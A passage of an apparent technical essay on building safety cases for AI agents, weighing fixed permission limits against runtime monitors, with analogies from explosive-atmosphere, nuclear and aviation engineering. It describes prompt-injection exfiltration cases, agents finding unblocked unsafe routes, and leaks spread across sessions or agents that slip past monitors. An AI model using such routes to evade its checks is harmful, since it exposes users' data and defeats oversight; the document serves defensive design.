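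Classifiers make errors in both directions. Suppose one misses 2% of harmful messages and holds 1% of harmless ones. If an attacker gets the agent to try 50 harmful messages, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it, so the chance may be much higher. A company that sends 10,000 harmless messages a day would also have 100 of them held for somebody to read.

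A classifier can't recognize some false statements from their text alone. To check "Your refund was issued on Tuesday," for example, it would need the payment record, and with that record, a simple date comparison would be more reliable than a classifier.

Monitors in general, which mostly judge actions rather than prose, have also been found to reduce unsafe actions but not to guarantee safety. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a study of household agents in which monitoring during operation cut unsafe actions by 65.37%, leaving about a third. In another study, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions on customer-service tasks, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. The survey rates the certainty of most such findings as very low, since each rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

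A classifier can be as deterministic as a gateway rule, returning the same score for the same text every time, but nobody can describe the set of texts it lets through. A solver can prove that a Cedar rule blocks every $500 refund, but no comparable proof shows that a classifier blocks every false homicide tip. The worst message that passes may be as harmful as the worst message anyone could write, so the classifier makes harm less likely without lowering the maximum harm across permitted traces.

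Using a classifier changes the safety case's claim from "the agent cannot send this" to "the agent will send this less than once in a stated number of messages". That number has to come from tests, including tests by people trying to get harmful text past the classifier. Anthropic says its new tooling blocked all the cases from its October report in tests. This is a sensible minimum, but the developers knew those cases when they built the tooling, so the result doesn't show how often it would miss new ones.

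The retailer should leave the classifier as little to judge as possible. If 95% of the refund agent's messages fit a template, the retailer can use the template for those and have the classifier read only the rest. At 200 messages a day, that leaves 10, few enough for an employee to read them all before they go out.

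## Check what permitted actions do in combination

Suppose the retailer's agent may read confidential files, including the prices that each supplier charges, and may email suppliers about orders. Reading the price file does no harm by itself, because the contents stay inside the company. An email to a supplier about a late delivery does no harm either. But if the agent reads the file and then tells one supplier what its rivals charge, the retailer could pay, say, $50,000 more for stock over the next year. In symbols,

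**H(read, then send) > H(read) + H(send).**

A reviewer who added up the harm from each action on its own would get zero.

Permission to send email is far more dangerous after the agent reads the file than before, because until then it could only guess at the prices. A gateway that checks only the email would have to detect the prices in its text, and the agent could reword or encode them. If the gateway also records that the agent has read the file, it doesn't need to interpret the text.

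Dangerous combinations are easy to overlook because there are so many possible combinations. A list of 12 permissions contains 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, before counting order and repetition. Pandey and colleagues used a solver to search a small model of a calendar agent with 11 actions. It found one sequence of three actions that broke a limit on total disclosure, and 29,337 such sequences of seven. Listing them all took about two minutes, but finding a shortest one took less than a tenth of a second. A reviewer who can formally describe the tools and the forbidden outcome can therefore use software to search for a bad sequence before the agent goes live.

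*ToolGuardian* (2026), a study of security rules for agents' tool calls, also found that combinations were harder to check than single actions. All three versions of its system could check single calls if they had the relevant facts. When the researchers removed the reasoning that connects data sources to destinations, the system still judged single calls correctly but failed on forbidden combinations.

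### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a violation. The result covers firewalls and reference monitors, so it also applies to an agent's gateway. Such a monitor can't see the future or any other run. It can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

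- Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair the breach.
- Every breach shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce this rule with two states. The monitor starts in "no file read", where it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches permanently to "file read", where it blocks every message.

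The rule against sending after reading is a history-dependent limit. To enforce it, the monitor needs to store only one bit, which records whether a read has occurred. A static limit can't store that bit. It can forbid reading or forbid sending, but if it permits both, it permits them in either order.

The two-state rule also blocks harmless work. If the agent opens a file of holiday dates, it can't answer a supplier for the rest of the run. Schneider points out that a stricter rule still prevents the original violation but may also stop acceptable runs, or in the extreme case all of them. The retailer can avoid some of this by making only confidential files change the state, provided somebody has marked them correctly.

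Schneider also shows that several monitors working together enforce all their rules at once, so none can permit an action that another blocks. A reviewer can therefore separately check the rule against sending after reading and the limit on the daily refund total.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, a later refinement by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can block from events that it can only observe. For example, the retailer might want to keep strangers' emails and private data out of the same run. If emails arrive without passing through the gateway, the gateway can't stop a stranger from writing after the agent has read private data. It can still block the agent from opening that email, or from reading private data after opening a stranger's email.

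### Lists of forbidden combinations

A gateway can extend the two-state rule to many pairs of actions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes one that sorts tool calls into types, such as "read" and "send outside", and records which types the agent has used in the session. Before each call, the gateway checks whether the call would complete a pair on a list of forbidden combinations.

Muruaga proves that a gateway can prevent forbidden outcomes by checking requests against a list of action pairs, under two main conditions. For every forbidden outcome, the list must contain at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires, and the gateway must handle requests one at a time. The gateway then refuses whichever action of a pair comes second, so the outcome can't occur. The proof holds for any model, but somebody must have thought of every forbidden outcome.

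Omitting even one forbidden pair from the list can let many attacks through. With a complete list, the gateway blocked all 544 data-theft attempts in InjecAgent, a public set of attacks on agents. After Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of them succeeded. Misclassified tools can also let attacks through. In another test, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because the benchmark's classifier had labeled two tools that send data out as "write" tools.

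Rules that forbid pairs of actions also miss longer sequences. An agent could read a confidential file, write its contents to a shared document and send that document in an internal message, without completing any forbidden pair. Muruaga's gateway catches this with a rule against those three actions in that order. The four settings in the AgentDojo tests each needed three to seven forbidden pairs and two to eight longer forbidden sequences.

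For the AgentDojo tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would resist the attack. The gateway cut the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four settings. Across all kinds of attack, 18 of 609 still succeeded, four of them because the list had no rule against reading and then deleting. Muruaga wrote the rules for these particular settings, so the data theft results show that the gateway enforces a good list, but they don't show that a company will write one.

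The agent also completed less of its legitimate work. Over 949 combinations of task and attack, its success rate fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person approved some of the actions the gateway had held. ToolGuardian likewise found that running the checks took little effort compared with writing the rules and defining exceptions for legitimate behavior.

### Rules about sets of runs

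Some rules don't meet Schneider's condition that a breach depends on one run alone. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a rule about a whole set of runs a hyperproperty, and one of their examples is a limit on average response time. A reviewer can check that the average in each run is below one second by looking at one run at a time. But if the rule is that the average over all runs must be below one second, whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

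The retailer could set a similar rule for the refund agent, requiring it to approve equally good claims at the same rate in two cities. A single refusal doesn't show whether the agent complies, so a gateway that judges each run separately can't enforce the rule.

Secrecy is often a rule of this kind too. To tell whether a message reveals a secret, a reviewer needs to know what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different, and only another run can show that. Schneider pointed out in 2000 that no monitor that watches one run at a time can enforce exactly this rule. Monitors sold for this purpose enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending anything after reading a file.

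Removing permitted behavior can break some rules about sets of runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies the rule that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because that set is always 0 and 1. Restricting the system to always output the secret bit adds no new behavior, but the output now reveals the secret every time. A "less permissive" result from a policy comparison is therefore weak evidence that a rule like this still holds, although it is good evidence that a static limit does.

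### A meeting time that reveals a secret

*Local Allow, Global Deny*, by Pandey and colleagues at the universities of Warwick and Hertfordshire, applies this theory to agents. It breaks what a user authorizes into five parts. The examples here are for an assistant that arranges meetings:

| Part | Requirement | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Actions stay within the user's task | The assistant forwards the calendar to a stranger |
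| Purpose | What the agent discloses depends only on information its purpose allows | The time it offers depends on why another time is busy |
| Provenance | Outputs don't draw on untrusted or unrelated sources in forbidden ways | It copies a meeting link from a stranger's email |
| Consent | Disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, singly and in total | It reveals one more day at a time until it has shared the whole month |
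| Delegation | The agent rechecks borrowed authority before using it | It books a room with an approval that a manager has withdrawn |

A monitor that checks one run at a time can enforce intent, consent and delegation if it keeps the right records. It can also enforce most of provenance exactly and the rest with some false alarms, but it cannot enforce purpose.

In the paper's main example, a user asks the assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share which times are free. The assistant can also see why the other times are busy, but the user hasn't allowed it to share that. Slots 10 and 11 are both free. The assistant offers slot 10 if a particular busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if that busy slot holds a confidential job interview. Both offers are correct and neither mentions the interview, but a colleague who knows the pattern can infer the interview from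 which slot the assistant offers.

Write *q*(t) for the request in run t, D(t) for the information that the purpose allows the agent to use, and α(t) for what the agent discloses. The purpose rule is

**for all runs t and t′, if q(t) = q(t′) and D(t) = D(t′), then α(t) = α(t′).**

In the example, the request and the free times are the same in both runs but the offers differ, so the pair breaks the rule. The proof that a monitor of single runs can't detect this is short:

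1. A run always matches itself, so a single run on its own never breaks the rule.
2. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore stay silent on every single run.
3. If it sees runs only one at a time, it never raises an alarm, so it detects no breach.

This is a different kind of limit from the undecidability result in *SoK*. A gateway avoids the undecidability problem because it can refuse a forbidden request without predicting it. Here the gateway has no forbidden request to refuse, because the user is happy for the assistant to offer either slot.

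The proof follows almost directly from the definition, and it does not rule out a monitor that raises false alarms. For example, a gateway could refuse every offer once the assistant has seen the reasons for busy times, but that would stop nearly all the scheduling along with the leak. The alternatives are to compare runs while the agent is working or to audit it afterwards on matched cases.

Comparing runs is difficult because language models vary their answers at random. An assistant that picks between two free slots by tossing a coin would offer different slots in half of all matched pairs, without revealing anything about the hidden reason. The auditor has to test whether the hidden reason changes how often the assistant offers each slot. That takes many runs, and Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number gives certainty for every possible agent.

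How much this matters depends on the secret. A choice between two slots reveals at most one bit. In a small shop, it may not matter if a colleague guesses that somebody has an interview, but one bit could be worth a great deal when a company is about to announce a merger. A reviewer should estimate that harm before requiring a monitor that compares runs.

### Model judges and live agents

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges of the scheduling example, using ten versions of it three times each. When the judges received one action at a time, eight never blocked the leaking case in 30 trials each. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it in three trials, but it also blocked a harmless control in one, so its blocks probably came from general caution. All nine blocked an obvious breach, in which the agent forwarded data to an outsider, in all 30 trials.

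The same models did much better when they saw both runs together. Eight each caught the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17 of 30. The extra information produced the improvement, though Llama's score suggests that a weaker model may miss the difference even when it is visible. The researchers prepared the matched pair for the models, but a company would have to create its own, for instance by running the request again with an ordinary meeting in place of the interview.

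Another experiment concerned a breach that a monitor of one run can catch. The researchers gave a live agent, Qwen3-30B, a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. They ran it 60 times under each of three conditions:

| Check on the agent | Runs that broke the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Each action must fit the user's purpose | 20 of 60 |
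| Total disclosure must stay within the agreed amount | 0 of 60 |

Checking each action separately made no measurable difference, because no single disclosure broke the limit. The cumulative check prevented every breach and blocked none of the harmless control runs. A second agent, Gemma-4, never broke the limit, even without a check.

The researchers also audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the scheduling leak and found none in 80 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7% at the 95% confidence level. If the model leaked once in every 100 runs, an audit of this size would miss it about 45% of the time (0.99^80). An early analysis mistakenly reported a hidden signal because the software counted a word that happened to vary, although the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions. An auditor needs to define in advance which differences between runs count as a disclosure.

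All these experiments used small, synthetic tasks, and only three models acted as agents. They show that the leak is possible and that judges of single actions miss it, but not how often it happens in real work. The researchers also examined the published designs of six guardrails, including CaMeL and Fides, and found none that compares runs, but they did not test the software. The proof doesn't depend on any of these experiments.

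### Never grant the dangerous combination

A defender of static limits could answer the supplier-price example by not giving one agent both permissions. If the agent can never send anything outside the company, no sequence of permitted actions leaks the prices, so the gateway doesn't need to keep a record of earlier actions.

In the best-known version of this advice, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. An agent with all three may follow an instruction that an attacker has planted in the untrusted content, collecting the private data and sending it out. People often assemble this combination by accident because they add tools from different suppliers one at a time. Willison advises them to avoid it entirely.

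Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. For the retailer's agent, the choices would be roughly these:

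| What the retailer withholds | What this prevents | What can still go wrong | What the retailer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from outsiders | Instructions planted by strangers | The agent leaks or damages data by mistake | The agent can't read customers' emails |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Theft of that data | The agent posts false statements on public sites | The agent can't look up an order |
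| Outside messages and changes to records | Direct leaks and damage | The agent misleads the employee who reads its summary | An employee has to send every reply |

All three designs prevent the attack in which a planted instruction makes the agent steal data, but they don't prevent the other failures in the table. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025) that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe, although it can cause harm even without private data. Meta says the rule is not sufficient against agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges.

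The retailer can often give up less by withholding only part of a property. Meta's example is an email assistant that may write only to trusted recipients. If the retailer's agent had this limit and no supplier were on the trusted list, it couldn't email the price file to suppliers, but it also couldn't email them about a late delivery. The retailer could instead use two agents, one that emails suppliers and one that reads prices, as long as neither can pass data to the other.

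Whether the Rule of Two is a static limit depends on how a company applies it. If the gateway never offers the third property, the limit is static. But Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, the agent might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The gateway must record the switch, so this version of the limit is history-dependent. Human approval is also a runtime control.

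Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest capability to withhold, but it is also easy to block only part of it. His collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes several such failures. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor tested Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could contact only a short list of internet domains. The list included Anthropic's own service, and the testers made the agent upload files to an attacker's account there. In another case, a web tool couldn't open addresses that the model had made up, but it could follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got the agent to spell out its user's name by following them. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

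Stricter limits make an agent somewhat less useful. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in June 2026, limits the outbound requests that could carry stolen data. Some functions stop working or work less well in this mode, so OpenAI's security chief recommends it only for people at elevated risk. Even with the mode on, planted text can reach the model and make its answer wrong.

Developers may prefer to rely on better models instead of giving anything up. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against three of its models when Claude Code ran in auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that such a review would stop an agent from installing a malicious package that looks like a normal step in testing its code. The result is useful evidence for a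 safety case that relies on the model and its monitor, but not for one meant to hold whatever the model does.

### Show the agent only the data its purpose allows

Withholding a permission wouldn't fix the meeting assistant, which has to read the calendar and offer a time. It leaks information even if every email it reads comes from a trusted colleague. Pandey and colleagues suggest producing each disclosure from a restricted view of the data. The calendar tool would return only "free" or "busy" for each slot.

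This prevents the leak because the assistant receives the same input whether the busy slot holds an interview or an ordinary meeting. It may still choose between slots 10 and 11 at random, but the chance of each is the same in both cases, so no one can infer the reason from the offer. The limit is static because the gateway only needs to block the tool that returns the reasons, and no monitor has to compare runs.

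The assistant becomes less useful because it can't suggest moving a lunch instead of an interview. If the user wants that help too, the company can run the assistant twice, once with the full calendar to advise the user privately and once with the restricted view to write to colleagues. The second run costs money, and the company must make sure that nothing passes to it from the first.

Restricting what an agent sees in one place doesn't hide a fact that it can find elsewhere. Hiding the reason for a calendar entry achieves nothing if the assistant can read the interview invitation in the user's inbox, or a note about the interview that it saved last week. The reviewer should trace every route by which the hidden fact could reach the agent.

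Some tasks require the agent to use secret information. An agent that negotiates with a supplier has to know the retailer's highest acceptable price, and every offer it makes reveals something about that price. No restricted view of the data can stop the offers from depending on the price without also leaving the agent unable to negotiate. The retailer must then either limit the offers, for instance with a fixed schedule of bids, or accept some leakage.

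### Harm spread over several runs

Suppose the gateway deletes its record whenever a run ends. On Monday, the agent reads the supplier prices and saves a summary in its notes. On Tuesday, a new run opens the notes and emails a supplier. The gateway allows the email because the new run hasn't opened the price file. Muruaga tested splitting actions across sessions like this and found that the gateway in *Bounded Agents* allows it, because its record covers only one session.

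The notes connect the two runs. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) observes that harm can build up in saved memory, shared documents, support tickets and anything else that persists between sessions and doesn't record where its contents came from. The retailer could have the gateway treat the notes as confidential once a confidential file has influenced them, but this requires a record that lasts between runs. A static alternative is to start every run with empty notes, but then the agent forgets what it learned about a customer the day before.

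Saved notes also complicate the Rule of Two, which applies to one session at a time. An agent might browse the web in one session and handle private data in the next. If it carries notes from the web into the second session, that session contains untrusted input even if it has no web access.

Attackers can spread misuse in the same way. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) found that monitors that score one agent's conversation at a time fail to catch misuse that is visible only across many accounts. A static limit on each account has the same weakness.

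### Harm spread over several agents

Several agents can together reveal private information that none of them holds alone. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) gives an example with three agents. One can match customer numbers to names, another has the purchases made under each customer number, and the third has insurance claims. Somebody who questions all three can work out that a customer named John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for heart problems.

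The researchers built 119 scenarios, some with harmful combinations and some with useful ones. They asked the agents to reason before answering, and two of the three models tested refused only 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions. Two defenses raised the rate:

| Defense | Sensitive questions blocked | Useful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent considers what the questioner might be trying to learn | 89%–97% | 53%–62% |
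| Agents share their histories and vote, and one objection blocks the answer | 86%–90% | 66%–70% |

With reasoning alone, the agents completed 64% to 76% of the useful tasks. Sharing histories therefore let them complete more useful tasks with a similar level of protection. The attacker received a correct plan for each scenario, so the tests are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. Both defenses depend on a model's judgment, and neither reliably blocks every harmful combination.

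The retailer could instead use a static limit by giving each agent a different set of customer numbers. Without a table that matches the sets, nobody can use the numbers to link purchases to names. But then the retailer also can't combine the records for useful purposes, such as warning customers who bought a faulty product. Removing the shared number doesn't guarantee privacy either, because a distinctive purchase or a date may still identify somebody.

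A limit on what each agent reveals doesn't solve the problem either. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that each agent in a chain can stay within its own leakage limit while the chain as a whole leaks far more. This can happen even if each agent's limit is zero. Let *s* be 1 if the retailer plans to close a shop and 0 if it doesn't. One agent tosses a fair coin and publishes the result, *r*, as 0 or 1. Another publishes 0 if *r* equals *s* and 1 if it doesn't. Each number on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the plan is, so it reveals zero bits about *s*, but anyone who sees both numbers can work out *s*.

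For a group of agents, the reviewer should therefore look for the worst trace they could produce together, across all the runs for which their shared data persists. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent reads supplier prices and saves reports in a folder, while its support agent reads and answers customers' emails and can open the same folder. The support agent's list of tools doesn't mention supplier prices, and the purchasing agent can't email anyone, but together they have private data, untrusted input and a way to send data out. If the support agent doesn't need the folder, the retailer can remove its access, and that static limit is enough to block this route.

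## How other industries combine fixed limits with controls during operation

Engineers who build chemical plants, reactors and aircraft also need a system to stay safe when one part of it can't be trusted. They use fixed limits where they can. How much control they add during operation depends largely on whether they can measure the danger and how fast it grows.

### Explosive atmospheres: a fixed limit carries most of the case

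A sensor in a refinery may sit in air mixed with flammable gas, where a spark from a broken wire could cause an explosion. One way to prevent this, called intrinsic safety, is to limit the electrical energy in the sensor's circuit so that no spark or hot surface there can ignite the gas. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets the requirements in IEC 60079-11, *Explosive atmospheres* (2023), whose abstract describes equipment in which "the electrical circuits themselves are incapable of causing ignition".

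Many designs use a diode safety barrier, a device on the wires that lead into the hazardous area. A fuse or resistor limits the current, and diodes divert excess voltage. The barrier is an enforcement point that keeps the energy reaching the gas below the limit, even if the control computer behind it fails and puts 250-volt mains power on the wires.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres* (2024), whose text is identical to the IEC's, requires that circuits not cause ignition "under the most onerous conditions". An assessor assumes the highest voltage that the outside connection may carry, the worst temperature and manufacturing tolerances, and the worst load, including cut or shorted wires. The assessor then adds faults, and can't leave out semiconductor failures on the grounds that they are rare. At the highest level of protection, called "ia", the circuit must stay safe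 with two failures of parts that meet the standard's construction requirements. The assessor also assumes that parts that don't meet those requirements fail in whatever way is worst, without counting these failures toward the two. With no more than one counted failure, the circuit must also have a safety factor of 1.5.

This is the electrical equivalent of testing the worst permitted trace. Intrinsic safety has an advantage because weak sparks don't add up the way refunds do. The heat from each spark disperses before the next, so even a thousand sparks do no damage if each is too weak to ignite the gas.

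Limits on voltage and current alone would not be enough, because cables and sensors can still store charge and release it all in one spark. The standard therefore also limits capacitance, the ability to store charge. At 50 volts, a circuit for use around the most easily ignited gases, such as hydrogen, may have at most 0.05 microfarads of capacitance, or 0.02 with the safety factor. An agent's saved notes store data in a similar way.

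Some circuits limit current with a transistor that reacts when the current rises. This is a runtime control, and the standard requires evidence about its delay. Until the transistor responds, a circuit for hydrogen may release at most 20 microjoules above its steady output. If it releases an extra 5 watts, the transistor has

**20 microjoules ÷ 5 watts = 4 microseconds**

to respond. The calculation is the same as for the loss before someone stops a runaway refund agent, but the numbers are far smaller. The 2023 edition newly permits this kind of current limiter at level "ia".

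The case also rests on assumptions about the site. The gas must belong to the group the equipment was built for, the air pressure must stay within a stated range, and the installer must not connect a cable that stores too much energy. The case covers only ignition. An intrinsically safe sensor can still send a false reading that leads an operator to open the wrong valve, so the plant needs other protection against that.

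### Nuclear plants: a limit and the means to stay within it

A power reactor needs far more energy to operate than it would take to damage it, so its operator can't make it safe by keeping the energy low. US regulation 10 CFR 50.36, *Technical specifications*, instead supplements each safety limit with several other requirements. The last column gives rough equivalents for the refund agent.

| Requirement | What it adds | For the refund agent |
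|---|---|---|
| Safety limits | Bounds on variables such as pressure, to protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material | Lose at most $20,000 a day |
| Automatic protection settings | Devices that correct a problem before it reaches the limit | The gateway refuses refunds that would exceed the total |
| Limiting conditions for operation | The minimum working equipment for safe operation | No refunds while the gateway can't read its record |
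| Surveillance | Tests, calibration and inspection | A weekly forbidden request that the gateway must refuse |
| Design features | Materials and layouts that affect safety | A separate account with no overdraft |
| Administrative controls | Procedures, records, review and reporting | A named person approves rule changes |

A limit written in a license doesn't hold the pressure down. In an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the safety analysis assumes that coolant pressure never exceeds 1,325 pounds per square inch (psi), and that number becomes the limit. Protective devices have to act earlier, because pressure keeps rising while they respond and gauges aren't perfect. Imagine that pressure can rise by 10 psi a second, the protection takes 3 seconds to stop the rise, and the gauge may read 15 psi too low. The highest acceptable setting is then

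**1,325 − (10 × 3) − 15 = 1,280 psi.**

The regulation also sets operating conditions because the protection has to be in working order. If the plant doesn't meet one, the operator must shut the reactor down or take a remedy that the specifications permit. Some of these conditions cover starting assumptions of the accident analysis that bear on the barriers. For instance, if the analysis assumed a certain water level, the operator has to maintain that level.

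Anyone writing a safety case for an agent could copy this rule directly. Every assumption in the case, such as a closed network or a tool account that can write to only one folder, would become a condition for running the agent, with a stated response if it stops being true. Such a rule would have required someone to confirm that the network was closed before each of Anthropic's tests of hacking skills.

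Surveillance deals with equipment that works on the first day and fails later. If a safety limit is exceeded, the regulation also requires the operator to shut down the reactor, investigate the cause, and get the NRC's authorization before restarting. If a gateway only refuses a refund and waits for the next request, nobody investigates what caused the refused request.

The newer Part 53 of the regulations, also in the eCFR, combines operating limits with limiting conditions too. It also limits how much radioactive material the reactor may hold where a release of that material could exceed the safety criteria. This is the nearest nuclear equivalent to paying refunds from an account that holds only $20,000, because the reactor can't release more material than it holds, whatever the operators do.

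Fixed numbers can go out of date. Section 50.36 dates from 1968, and in July 2026 the NRC proposed to revise much of the surrounding regulation. The major provisions listed in NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let plants propose alternatives to some fixed criteria, but they don't include section 50.36. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency proposed this because many existing numbers reflect what engineers knew when they wrote the rules. Section 50.36 requires applicants to summarize the reasons for their specifications. A retailer should do the same for its $500 cap, so that whoever wants to raise it next year knows what it was meant to protect.

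### Aviation: a simple controller takes over

Aircraft engineers sometimes want to use control software that is too complex to verify. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for this problem. An untrusted controller normally runs the system. A monitor tracks the system's state and hands control to a simpler, verified controller before the untrusted one can cause harm. Sha later gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its backup controller used control laws from the older 747, and the newer controller was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range where the backup could stabilize it.

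Standard practice F3269, from the standards body ASTM International, describes the same approach for aircraft with complex functions, under the name run-time assurance. The developer has to verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to a high standard, but not the complex function itself. Proponents of static limits want to divide verification the same way between the limits and the AI agent.

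The hard part is deciding when to switch. Let *R* be the set of states from which the trusted controller can still keep the aircraft safe. Let Δ be the longest time that can pass between one check by the monitor and the moment the trusted controller takes effect after the next. The monitor must switch if

**the aircraft could leave R within Δ, whatever the untrusted controller does.**

An aircraft that is safe now may already be unable to stay safe. A drone flying toward a boundary at 20 meters per second, and able to brake at 5 meters per second squared, needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5), or 40 meters, to stop. If it is one meter from the boundary, it hasn't crossed it yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

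The monitor also has to allow for the delay. If Δ is half a second and the untrusted controller accelerates the drone at 4 meters per second squared, the drone covers 10.5 meters in that time and reaches 22 meters per second. Braking from that speed takes 48.4 meters, so the monitor must switch at least 58.9 meters from the boundary. If a fixed limit on the motors holds the drone to 20 meters per second, the switching distance falls to 50 meters. The drone still needs the monitor, but the fixed limit lets it fly closer to the boundary before the monitor has to act.

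For the refund agent, the state is the day's refund total, and the distance to the boundary is $20,000 minus that total. The fallback is to refuse further refunds and leave them to a person, which is tolerable for a few hours. Other agents may be unable to stop safely. For example, stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database could leave both copies unusable. A safety case that relies on switching to a fallback therefore needs evidence about the fallback as well as the monitor.

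### UL 4600: check the safety case against experience

UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products first published in 2020, requires companies to have a safety case and maintain it after launch. They do this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to claims in the case. For example, a company might claim that its vehicles pass within a meter of a cyclist at most once in 10,000 encounters. If the fleet's records show a rate of five in 10,000, the claim is wrong even if nobody was hurt, and the company has to correct the vehicle or the argument.

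An indicator can also test a case built on static limits. Each night, the retailer could compare the payment system's refunds with the gateway's approvals. Even one refund with no matching approval would show that money can leave by another route, which contradicts the first premise of the argument from pre-authorization. The comparison would reveal a bypass within a day, but the gateway still has to prevent the harm because the comparison doesn't block anything.

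Researchers have rarely studied this kind of evidence for agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, and classified 105 as mainly about behavior and only 14 as mainly about whether an assurance remains valid over time. An agent can drift as its memory, model or workflow changes. A gateway's rules don't drift that way, but the tools and accounts behind them do change, as when someone gave Tymshare's compiler access to the billing directory.

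### Safety-case frameworks for AI

In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors proposed one of the first general frameworks for AI safety cases, in a paper titled *Safety Cases*. It concerns catastrophes rather than bad refunds, but its main categories of argument also fit smaller harms:

- **Inability:** the AI system is too weak to cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the system might be able to cause the harm, but the measures around it prevent this.
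- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the harm despite those measures, but it reliably behaves as intended.

A fourth category, for much more capable systems, relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned credibility.

Static permissions count as control. They are easy to mistake for inability because people naturally say that the agent "cannot" issue a $500 refund, but the model can request one, and only the gateway prevents the payment. Static limits therefore don't support an inability argument, which would have to hold even without the gateway. Inability arguments about hacking have also become much harder to make since 2024, because models have now broken into real organizations' systems during tests. Safety cases for such models therefore depend more on control and trustworthiness.

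More recent frameworks call for evidence from after launch as well as before it. Lee and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, offer templates that break a top-level claim into smaller ones and match each to an argument and evidence, with criteria for whether the evidence is traceable and sufficient. They also propose software to build each version of the case, a validator that a regulator or accredited outsider would use to check it, and a registry to store approved versions. Results from operation would feed back into the case.

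Their scheme accepts formal proofs alongside test results, expert judgment and field data, so it could include a proof about the gateway's rules. It also covers comparative arguments that a system is no worse than what it replaces. A retailer could use one to choose its tolerable harm *h*, based on how much its human staff lose to mistaken refunds in a year. But Lee and colleagues warn that many of the people and systems used as baselines never received formal certification.

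Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, go further and argue that no single layer of enforcement can make an agent safe. Their example is a robot that a caregiver sends to check on residents in three rooms:

1. Before the robot looks at its surroundings, a user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intent, the home's policies and ethical rules. It rejects a visit during rest hours, for example.
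2. An operational layer checks whether current conditions are among those for which the robot is certified. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor.
3. A functional layer controls the robot's movements as they happen.

Each layer needs information the previous layer doesn't have, so the paper concludes that one check can't do all three jobs. If conditions fall outside the certified range, the robot must restrict its plan or hand over control to a person.

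The paper's guarantees are probabilities combined by the chain rule. If each of three layers succeeds 99% of the time when the earlier ones have, the whole system is safe in 0.99³, or about 97%, of runs, and about 30 of every 1,000 runs would fail. A static limit that passes the worst-trace test gives a stronger guarantee, but it covers a narrower claim.

The argument by Bensalem and colleagues doesn't rule out static limits as a complete safety case for some agents. A gateway that enforces static limits can consult current facts, such as whether a room is closed. The paper also counts a failure to carry out the user's intent as unsafe, but for the agent that adds items to an office shopping list, such a failure wastes a few minutes, and nobody needs a separate layer to prevent it. The argument is stronger for robots, because a permitted movement can become dangerous when someone steps into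 the corridor.

### What AI developers report

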